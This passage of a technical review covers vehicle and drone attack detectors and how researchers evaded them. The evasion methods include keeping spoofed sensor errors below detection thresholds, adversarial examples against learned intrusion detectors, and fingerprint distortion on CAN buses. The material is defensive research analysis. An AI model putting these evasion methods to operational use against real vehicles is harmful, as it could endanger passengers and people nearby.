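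Vuong and colleagues consider faster detection a more consistent benefit. Over nine attack periods, the average delay before the first correct alarm fell from 1.66 to 1.30 seconds, including about one second to collect and process the data. The delay fell in six periods, stayed the same in two and rose slightly in one. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers 36 metres in 1.3 seconds.

In both studies the robot sat on a stand with its wheels turning freely, and a power supply replaced the battery. This made the experiments repeatable but removed the changes in friction, load and battery charge that make physical readings hard to interpret on a road. The attacker did not try to avoid detection in either study.

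### Predicting the vehicle's next state

A threshold on power or speed has to allow for everything the vehicle normally does. A detector can be stricter if it knows what the vehicle has just been told to do. *Detecting attacks against robotic vehicles* (2018) introduced such a method, called Control Invariants, which combines the vehicle's physical properties, its control program and the laws of motion in one model. In simplified notation, the model predicts the next state from the present state x and the command u:

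x̂(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

The state includes quantities such as position and orientation. The matrices A and B describe how this particular vehicle responds, and engineers estimate them from recorded journeys. The difference between the measurement y and the prediction is the residual:

r(t+1) = y(t+1) − C x̂(t+1)

where C converts the state into the quantities that the sensors measure. Wind, friction and sensor noise make single residuals unreliable, so the detector adds them up over a short window and raises an alarm when

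Σ |r| > τ

In one example, the threshold τ is 91 degrees of accumulated error in the roll angle (sideways tilt) over 2.6 seconds. The 2018 study applied the method to eleven robotic vehicles and reports that it detected attacks on sensors, motor signals and control parameters.

Another common version takes its prediction from an extended Kalman filter, which many drones already use to combine readings from several sensors into one estimate of position and orientation.

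### Staying below the threshold

An attacker who knows the threshold τ can keep the sum just below it in every window. Suppose a detector receives ten readings a second, adds up the heading error over each two-second window and has a threshold of 60 degrees. A constant error of 2.5 degrees gives a total of 50, so there is no alarm, and the next window starts from zero. If the drone flies at 5 metres a second and nothing else corrects its course, it moves 44 centimetres sideways in each window.

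| Time | Distance flown | Sum in the latest window | Distance from the intended path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 10 m | 50° | 0.4 m |
| 20 seconds | 100 m | 50° | 4.4 m |
| 200 seconds | 1,000 m | 50° | 44 m |
| 1,000 seconds | 5,000 m | 50° | 218 m |

The numbers are illustrative, but *Out of Control* (Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman, 2019) demonstrated the effect on a real drone, a real rover and simulated versions of both. The attacker can run code on the vehicle and falsify its sensor readings, but does not control the operating system or know the vehicle's exact build. Recordings of five to seven missions were enough for the attacker to build an accurate model of the vehicle and use it to estimate the detector's threshold.

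The table gives the average deviation over five missions. Each mission was 50 metres long, except for the real rover's, which was 36 metres.

| Vehicle | With Control Invariants | With the Kalman filter detector | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone | 11 m | 8 m | 8 m |
| Simulated rover | 14 m | 11 m | 11 m |
| Real drone | 11 m | 8 m | 8 m |
| Real rover | 11.2 m | 9 m | 9 m |

Running both detectors gave no more protection than the stricter one alone, because an attack that stayed below the lower threshold also stayed below the higher one. The strictness of the threshold mattered more than the number of detectors. The deviation in simulation fell to 4 metres with the limit published for another drone, 5.6 degrees over 1.8 seconds.

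Longer missions were possible only in simulation. Dash and colleagues say that the deviation grew almost linearly with distance, but they report 30 metres after 100 metres of flight and just over 100 metres after 5 kilometres. If the deviation were proportional to distance, it would have reached 1.5 kilometres, so the drone must have drifted much more slowly after the first 100 metres.

The detector was especially weak during landing. The model predicted steady flight well, but on the real drone its estimate of the roll angle was up to 11 degrees off when the drone switched to landing. A detector that tolerates such errors also tolerates larger false values when the drone is close to the ground. In one real flight, the drone did not land when commanded and kept climbing. In simulation, the researchers made a drone crash. They suggest separate thresholds for steady flight, take-off and landing,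 but did not test them.

Another attack delayed the readings, without changing them, for less than the length of the detection window. It lengthened drone missions by about 30 per cent and rover missions by more than 50 per cent.

### More accurate predictions and a running total

Later detectors reduce the attacker's freedom by predicting the vehicle's behaviour more accurately and by not resetting the sum after each window. In *SAVIOR*, Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020) tested their detector on open-source controllers for aerial and ground vehicles. It uses a non-linear model, which suits a drone better than a linear one because the effect of a command depends on how the drone is already moving. It also keeps a cumulative sum for the whole mission.

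*PID-Piper* (Dash, Li and colleagues, 2021) replaced the equations with a neural network that retains information from earlier inputs. Most drones steer with a PID controller, which calculates a correction from the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The network learns to predict the controller's output. The detector adds each difference between prediction and output, less an allowance b for ordinary differences, to a cumulative sum S, as introduced earlier. If S exceeds a threshold, the network takes over the steering until the attack stops.

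In the earlier example, let b be 1 degree and the threshold 18 degrees, and let S never fall below zero. A constant error of 2.5 degrees now adds 1.5 degrees per reading and triggers an alarm after 13 readings, or 1.3 seconds. But an error of 0.9 degrees never triggers an alarm, and over 5 kilometres it would still take the drone 79 metres off course. A running total therefore reduces the error an attacker can sustain undetected from τ per window to b per reading, and a smaller b requires more accurate predictions.

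PID-Piper's predictions were within about 1 degree of the controller's output on average, and within 1.4 degrees in winds of up to 35 kilometres an hour. In simulated 5-kilometre flights, Dash and colleagues compared PID-Piper with Control Invariants, SAVIOR and SRR, a recovery system that replaces suspicious sensor readings with calculated ones.

| Simulated drone | Detector | Threshold | Deviation |
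|---|---|---|---|
| ArduCopter | Control Invariants | 91° in 3 seconds | More than 160 m |
| ArduCopter | SRR | 22° in 1 second | More than 140 m |
| ArduCopter | PID-Piper | About 18°, running total | Less than 10 m |
| PX4 | SAVIOR | 60°, running total | 70 m |
| PX4 | PID-Piper | About 18°, running total | 10 m |

On three real vehicles, hidden attacks during 50-metre missions caused deviations of 10 to 14 metres without protection and 1 to 3.5 metres with PID-Piper.

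With SAVIOR and PID-Piper, the deviation stopped growing with distance, which the example does not predict. This may depend on what the attacker falsifies. A constant error in the reported position moves the drone by a fixed amount, whereas a constant error in heading takes it further off course with every metre. The attack could also be the reason, because Dash and colleagues reused code that they had designed for detectors with a fixed window in their 2019 study. They chose the largest false values that each detector would accept, but do not describe an attack designed around the allowance b.

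Dash and colleagues report no false positives for PID-Piper because they count a false alarm only if the mission then fails. PID-Piper took over unnecessarily in three of 30 attack-free missions, all three of which succeeded. The missions lasted about three minutes each, so this amounts to about two false alarms per hour of flight. If every unnecessary takeover or alarm is counted, Control Invariants had seven in 30 missions, SRR six and SAVIOR four.

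A network that can steer the vehicle makes a false alarm much less harmful and also helps in a real attack. When Dash and colleagues openly falsified readings, with errors of more than 20 degrees or 20 metres, every unprotected simulated mission ended in a crash. PID-Piper brought the vehicle to within 10 metres of its destination in 25 of 30 missions, compared with four for SRR. No mission with Control Invariants or SAVIOR succeeded, but those systems were designed only to detect attacks, and the researchers had added the ability to take over control themselves.

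PID-Piper resists attacks partly because of its choice of inputs. Velocity, acceleration and other closely related quantities amplify a false reading, so the researchers removed many of them. The average error in the predicted roll angle under attack then fell from 5.85 to 0.86 degrees. The network also gives less weight to an input that suddenly differs from its recent values. A false reading that changes slowly would presumably get past this filter, because it never differs much from its recent values.

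Nobody tried to deceive the network itself in these tests. Dash and colleagues discuss adversarial examples, but consider black-box attacks difficult because a drone is a closed system that an attacker cannot easily query. They also assume that the training data are clean and that the attacker does not falsify all sensors at once. Pattabiraman (2022), one of the designers, acknowledges that PID-Piper cannot handle simultaneous attacks on several sensors, such as satellite positioning and the gyroscope. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) presents the group's successor to PID-Piper, DeLorean, which tries to identify which sensors are under attack and replaces their readings with earlier states of the vehicle.

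### Adversarial examples against drone detectors

Aboelmagd, Mishra and colleagues, in *Impact of Query and Non-Query Black-Box Evasion Attacks on UAV Intrusion Detection*, did try to deceive the learned model. Their paper, mainly from Florida State University, has no printed date but cites a conference held in June 2025. They used two data sets from the same model of small drone, the DJI Tello EDU. The data set for training the detectors has 31 physical features, such as position and velocity, and 34 network features. The attacker's data set comes from a similar but separate test set-up and has 16 physical and 37 network features.

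This separation tests a black-box attacker more strictly than splitting one recording in two, as Longari and colleagues did with car traffic. However, the paper does not explain how an example built from 53 features can be applied to a detector that takes 65.

The detectors learned to recognise false position data that divert the drone. The researchers then used two groups of methods to disguise attacks. In the transfer methods, the attacker prepares examples on a substitute model, using either the gradient methods described earlier or Carlini and Wagner's method, which looks for the smallest change that alters the model's decision.

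The query group needs no substitute, because the attacker repeatedly tests inputs on the real detector. The boundary attack uses only the detector's decisions. Zeroth-order optimisation, or ZOO, also uses its scores and estimates the gradient for feature k from two of them:

g(k) = [f(x + h·e(k)) − f(x − h·e(k))] / 2h

Here f is calculated from the detector's scores, and h·e(k) is a small change in feature k alone. If the two values of f are 0.62 and 0.58 and h is 0.1, the estimated gradient is 0.2. Estimating the gradient for 65 features takes 130 queries, and the attacker needs a new estimate after each step.

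The table shows the share of attack samples that each detector recognised.

| Detector | No disguise | Gradient methods | Carlini and Wagner | Boundary attack | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.4% | 8.5% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| Support vector machine | 95.9% | 68.3% | 36.2% | 40.5% | 36.1% |
| Simple neural network | 99.4% | 76.7% | 80.8% | 89.8% | 47.5% |
| Convolutional network | 99.7% | 54.2% | 73.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
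| Network with memory | 99.6% | 68.6% | 34.8% | 39.3% | 32.0% |

Aboelmagd and colleagues conclude that query attacks consistently do more damage. Their table supports this for ZOO, which lowered the five models' average detection rate to 34 per cent, but only partly for the boundary attack. That attack left the rate at 50 per cent, compared with 55 for the gradient methods and 47 for Carlini and Wagner's method. They also call query attacks more realistic because the attacker does not need to know the model. However, these attacks still require access to the detector's outputs, and there is no reason for a drone to send those to an outsider, so Dash and colleagues' doubts seem better founded on this point.

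The random forest's collapse is weak evidence about random forests in general, because this one had only five trees, each at most two levels deep. There is also reason to doubt the other results. Disguising the attacks should not change how a detector treats normal data, yet the convolutional network's false alarm rate was 9.9 per cent without disguise, 39.5 per cent with Carlini and Wagner's method and 0.2 per cent with ZOO. The tests may have used different normal samples, or the researchers may have altered those samples too.

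It is also unclear whether the altered samples were still attacks. The paper's formulas start from a normal sample and change it slightly, rather than starting from false position data. If the experiments did the same, a detector that classified the result as normal may have been right. A flight with the altered readings would have answered this, but the researchers changed only recorded data. Their results therefore show that drone detectors can be sensitive to small changes in their input, but not that an attacker could divert a drone this way.

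### Adding physics to a platoon's detector

Each vehicle in a platoon adjusts its speed using data from its own sensors and from other vehicles. In *Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), Sun, Alpcan and colleagues studied attackers who interfere with the platoon and add adversarial changes to the data to hide the interference from a neural network. The paper's detector combines deep learning with knowledge of how the vehicles move, and is meant to complement adversarial training.

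A simple case shows why the physics helps. If g is the gap between two vehicles, v₁ the speed of the one in front and v₂ the speed of the one behind, then after a short time Δt

g(t + Δt) = g(t) + (v₁ − v₂)Δt

Suppose both vehicles report 25 metres a second and the gap is 10 metres. If the rear vehicle's radar measures a gap of 9 metres one second later, the front vehicle must have averaged 24 metres a second, or one of the readings is false. A small change to the reported speed may cause a neural network to miss the attack, but it does not remove this contradiction. The attacker would also have to falsify the radar reading, or keep the false speed within the radar's measurement error.

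In a detailed traffic simulator, Sun and colleagues' method doubled the F1 score compared with existing detectors. F1 cannot exceed 1, so the baseline score was at most 0.5, which means the method was compared with a detector that performed poorly under these attacks. The smallest distance between vehicles also increased. This result is more informative about safety, because F1 counts a missed attack that closes the gap by a few centimetres the same as one that causes a collision.

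This approach may work better in simulation than on real vehicles. Simulated vehicles obey equations that the detector's designer can know exactly, whereas a real lorry brakes differently when it is loaded, on a slope or on a wet road. For real lorries, the physical part of the detector would need a wider tolerance, so an attacker could make larger changes to the data without being detected.

### From small machines to production vehicles

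A moving vehicle can turn a small false reading into a large physical effect. When Dash and colleagues falsified a drone's satellite position, the position error stayed below 20 centimetres, but the drone, which was supposed to fly straight, rolled between −10 and 20 degrees. Its controller kept correcting for the false error as it would for wind. The same error would have looked harmless if added to a recorded flight, because the recorded drone would have continued on its original course.

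Experiments with moving vehicles can also show that an undetected attack does little damage. Some of the drones that Dash and colleagues attacked in 2019 overshot their path so far that a built-in safety function made them land. The detector had missed the attack, but the attacker did not get the intended result. A car has similar safeguards, and usually a driver who would notice a drift to one side and steer against it, but who could not correct a sudden brake failure so easily.

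Deviations that are acceptable for a drone are too large for a car. Dash and colleagues count a mission as successful if the vehicle ends within 10 metres of its destination, which is twice the usual error of its satellite receiver. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has only 85 centimetres on each side. Even the best-protected machine in the PID-Piper tests, a drone, deviated by 1 metre, which would put this car over the lane line.

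The researchers also produced the attacks on these drones and rovers in software, by changing readings inside the vehicle, rather than with false radio signals or sound. This shows what happens once a false reading has arrived, but not how precisely an attacker outside the vehicle could control that reading. The method is a closer match for an intruder who is already on the network. But the drones and rovers ran open-source control software that anyone can study, whereas an intruder in a car faces dozens of ECUs from different suppliers, with private message formats and control programs. Five to seven recorded missions were enough to model a drone, but the researchers did not measure how much driving it would take to model a car.

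## Reviews of the literature and what is known of detectors in use

Each experiment so far used a few vehicles or machines and assumed a particular kind of attacker. A review can compare those assumptions across many studies.

### How one review chose its 150 papers

Serag and colleagues first published their review of CAN security in October 2025 and later revised it. They searched eight major security conferences for papers published up to 1 June 2025 and found 123, of which 28 met their criteria. They then followed citations to and from those papers, accepting any type of publication, until they found no new eligible ones. Of the final 150 papers, 43 propose attacks, 100 propose defences and 7 propose both.

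When several papers had the same purpose and received the same assessment, the reviewers kept only the earliest. The review therefore covers the range of ideas well but leaves out most repeat tests. It would have excluded, for example, a later paper that confirmed a known detector's result on twenty more cars. As a result, the review cannot show how consistently a result holds from one vehicle to another.

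Seventeen of the defence papers also count as sources of attack techniques, because attackers can use fingerprints too. Manufacturers do not publish which ECU sends which message, but an attacker who measures clock skews on the bus can group messages by sender.

Some of the reviewers, including Vireshwar Kumar, also wrote the DUET paper. They know the attack in detail but are also judging their own work and its competitors. The reviewers have published a spreadsheet giving the reasons for each rating, so others can check the ratings.

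### What the review counts as effective

Serag and colleagues rate each defence separately against each attack, using six criteria:

- whether it prevents the attack, detects it or only slows it down
- whether it covers most variants of the attack and types of attacker
- how much computing it demands of the ECUs
- how much it delays or adds to bus traffic
- how much existing hardware and software must change
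- whether anyone has analysed or tested it on CAN

To count as effective, a defence must prevent the attack, cover most variants and attackers, and score at least moderately on computing, traffic and compatibility. An analysis is enough for the last criterion, so a defence can count as effective without anyone having tried it on a real bus.

By this standard a detector alone is never effective, because detecting an attack does not prevent it. The reviewers consider physical detectors accurate enough to be combined with a device that would prevent impersonation by destroying suspicious messages. That view is optimistic for designs such as SIMPLE, whose false rejections would have destroyed many genuine messages on a busy bus.

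The reviewers rate physical detectors as offering neither prevention nor wide coverage against four other attacks, including tampering with a message in transit and forcing errors on another ECU. They are more positive about detectors that locate the sender on the cable, which they say work against all three types of attacker.

### Ratings for distorted fingerprints

The review treats cloaking and DUET as variants of one attack, which distorts a physical fingerprint. It rates this attack as highly replicable, meaning that it exploits the CAN standard itself, is at most moderately difficult and needs no physical access. DUET alone would not qualify, because it needs two compromised ECUs and the reviewers class any such attack as difficult. However, they cite later work in which a single ECU distorts the victim's voltage by controlling individual bits.

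The table shows what the ratings list as missing from six defences against this attack.

| Defence | How it hinders the attacker | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Partly random identifiers, as in RAID | The victim's identifier is hard to copy | Wide coverage |
| Secret gaps between messages | The victim's sending time is hard to predict | Wide coverage |
| Monitoring of errors on the bus | Interference leaves traces in the error counts | Prevention, wide coverage |
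| No automatic repetition of failed messages | The attacker has fewer chances to interfere | Prevention, wide coverage |
| A guard device at every ECU | It can cut off a compromised ECU | Compatibility with existing hardware |
| Relays that divide the bus | They can cut off the attacker's section | Compatibility with existing hardware |

Serag and colleagues say that one defence is effective against distorted fingerprints. By elimination, it must be a detector that watches individual bits and physical features within each message, such as ERACAN. They list fingerprint distortion among the attacks that such a detector can recognise, but not among their examples of attacks that ERACAN stops. Zhaozhou Tang helped design ERACAN and co-wrote the review, so an independent test would be especially useful.

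The reviewers expect fingerprint distortion to remain a problem on the newer CAN FD and its successor, CAN XL, but leave the question open for 10BASE-T1S, a form of automotive Ethernet. They inferred this from the standards and did not test the attacks on those networks.

### How a weaker attacker makes a defence look better

Of the review's three types of attacker, the weakest can only send valid messages, the next can also control individual bits, and the strongest can do all of this and also control the electrical signal. A defence that withstands the strongest attacker therefore withstands the other two, but one that withstands the weakest may still fail against the others.

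A detector by Zhou and colleagues measures the length of individual bits instead of the intervals between messages. Liu and colleagues give its detection rate as 99.76 per cent and list as an advantage that software cannot imitate this fingerprint, although it can imitate clock skew. That is true if the attacker leaves the CAN controller to send the bits, but Serag and colleagues list changing the length of bits among the abilities of their second attacker, who may need only remote access. An experiment would be needed to find out whether such an attacker could match another ECU's bit length closely enough to evade the detector, because the reported detection rate does not measure this.

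The same problem affects the response to an attack. CAN's rules require an ECU to stop sending after too many errors, so a defender can silence a compromised ECU by causing errors in its messages. An attacker who bypasses the CAN controller can ignore this rule and keep sending.

The reviewers imagined an ideal bus with secure channels, guaranteed sending times and keys that the manufacturer could quickly revoke. Even on this bus, a compromised ECU could send false values over its own channel, so they recommended more research on checking messages against the vehicle's physical state.

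### Seventeen papers' detectors on the same data

Most detector papers use their own recordings, so their scores are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues reimplemented detectors from 17 of the papers they surveyed and ran them on common data. Their test bench used the electronics of a 2014 Toyota Corolla, with three ECUs and 23 kinds of message.

Cho and Shin's timing detector was the only ECU fingerprint detector in the comparison. The survey left out voltage detectors, and attacks that poison voltage fingerprints, because each detector needs measurements taken at its own sampling rate and from its own part of the message. It therefore provides no independent check of Viden, Scission or DUET.

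Its masquerade test is also unsuitable for a timing detector. Silencing an ECU for long periods proved too difficult, so the researchers changed the contents of recorded messages. The altered messages kept their original arrival times, and therefore the genuine sender's clock skew, so a perfect clock-skew detector should have accepted every one.

The researchers discuss two of the simpler detectors in detail. The first, by Gmiden and colleagues, measures the time between messages. It missed all the masquerade messages, because their timing was normal, and all the malicious diagnostic messages, because diagnostic messages have no regular interval to compare with. The second, by Müter and colleagues, measures how varied the identifiers on the bus are. It also missed the masquerade, because the identifiers stayed the same.

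The survey lists no original score for either detector, so the difference from the original claims cannot be calculated. A rough comparison is possible for detectors that monitor message contents. In the original papers, one such detector had an accuracy of 97.8 per cent and another caught all anomalies. In the new tests, Liu and colleagues describe this type's detection rate as relatively low. The new tests used different attacks, so the result shows that the original scores do not carry over easily to other attacks, but not that they were wrong.

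The comparison may even overstate how well the detectors work. Where a paper did not specify a setting, the researchers adjusted it separately for each data set to get the best result. An engineer cannot do this in a car, because the attack is not known in advance.

Accuracy is also misleading on these data. The masquerade recording has 456,790 normal messages and 9,331 malicious ones, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 98.0 per cent accurate. For the diagnostic attacks, the survey reports an accuracy of 1 and a recall of zero for Gmiden and colleagues' detector. The two figures cannot both be exactly right, because a detector that missed every attack message in those recordings would be at most 98.7 per cent accurate.

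### Reviews of detectors that adapt

*Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues, 2024) reviews 65 papers on vehicles, power grids, factories and other machines, published between 2013 and November 2023. Only four are in its section on vehicles.

They describe drift as a change in the joint probability of a measurement X and its correct label Y:

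P(X, Y) at time t ≠ P(X, Y) at time t + 1

In a "virtual" drift, only the measurements change. A car that moves from city streets to a motorway reports higher speeds, but the same combinations of speed and engine revolutions are still normal. In a "real" drift, the correct label for a given measurement changes. If two ECUs' voltages shift as they warm up, a reading of 2.02 volts may belong to one ECU in the morning and to the other in the afternoon. Poisoning attacks exploit the detector's need to follow real drift, because following it means changing the label given to a measurement.

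Moriano and colleagues distinguish blind adaptation, which updates the model on a fixed schedule, from informed adaptation, which updates it only when there is a sign of change. Informed adaptation gives an attacker fewer opportunities to influence the model than the regular updates of blind adaptation, but an attacker who can produce the sign of change can choose when the model updates.

Of the four vehicle studies, one covers the detection of faulty speed and acceleration readings, one covers false messages in a simulated self-driving car, and two cover attacks on drones. None deals with voltage or clock fingerprints. The attacks studied include false satellite positions and radio jamming, but not poisoning of the detector's updates. The study of speed readings used data from a single trip of 2,980 seconds, with artificial errors inserted. The review's clearest example of corrupted training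 data comes from forecasting electricity demand.

*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) describes a detector for computer networks that stores old examples and learns from them again at every update, so that it does not forget earlier attacks. According to the study, if an attacker gives one stored example a false label, the error returns in each later update. Cho and Shin's timing detector uses a moving average, so the influence of a false batch gradually fades. A vehicle detector with stored examples would need some way to check them, but the 2026 study did not test such a check.

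### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 155 requires the manufacturer to implement measures for each vehicle type to detect and prevent attacks, support the manufacturer's own monitoring and allow forensic analysis afterwards. An annex lists malicious messages on internal networks, such as CAN, among the threats. The regulation does not prescribe a technique, a detection rate or a limit on false alarms.

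ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, also requires monitoring, but mainly of information about new threats and weaknesses. The organisation has to collect this information and decide which threats and weaknesses affect its products. This is work for a security team and does not by itself require a device on the bus. The standard expressly leaves the choice of technology open.

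Neither text includes a test for evasion or poisoning of a learned detector, but both could still apply indirectly. The UN regulation requires a process for checking whether security measures remain effective as new threats appear, and a published attack such as DUET would be a new threat to a car with a voltage detector. The manufacturer and the approval authority decide how thoroughly to investigate it.

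### Signs of use in production cars

Neither Serag and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues identify a manufacturer or supplier that uses physical fingerprints in a production car. Many of the detectors they describe were tested in real cars, but as research devices rather than products. The reviews do not rule out such products, because both concentrate on research papers and companies have good reason to keep the design of a detector private. Even a public claim to detect "anomalies on the CAN bus" would not show which method a product uses, since it could describe a message counter as well as a voltage detector.

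Liu and colleagues think manufacturers are unlikely to adopt voltage detectors because these need oscilloscopes, cost too much and require changes to the network. This is an opinion about the market, and the cost objection is too broad, since Viden and SIMPLE were designed for cheap measuring hardware. The survey makes a stronger point about computing power, describing a typical low-end ECU as having a few hundred kilobytes of memory, far less than the laptop on which Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tested Maverick.

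Adding a detector to an existing car can be difficult. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which the diagnostic port gave access to the internal traffic of a 2012 Buick Regal, but not to that of a 2019 Chevrolet Malibu or a 2019 Chevrolet Cruze. A plug-in detector would have nothing to monitor in cars like the two Chevrolets. The same barrier would have obstructed the external computers used to mount attacks in several of the car experiments.

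### Why the lack of reported attacks proves little

The attacks on physical-property detectors in both reviews are research demonstrations, and neither review cites a case of a criminal deceiving one in a customer's car. If few cars have these detectors, such cases would be rare even if the attacks were easy.

A successful attack would also be hard to notice. Evasion by definition produces no alarm, and proving that someone had distorted a voltage fingerprint would require voltage recordings, which an ordinary ECU cannot make. Intruders can also remove other traces. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which the malicious code erased all evidence of itself after the attack. In another, researchers removed a car's airbag control unit and replayed its earlier answers, and the diagnostic software reported that the unit was present and free of errors.

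Even a discovered attack may not become public. The UN regulation requires manufacturers to report new attacks to the approval authority at least once a year, but not to the public. If one attack in a hundred became public, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that none of ten attacks did.
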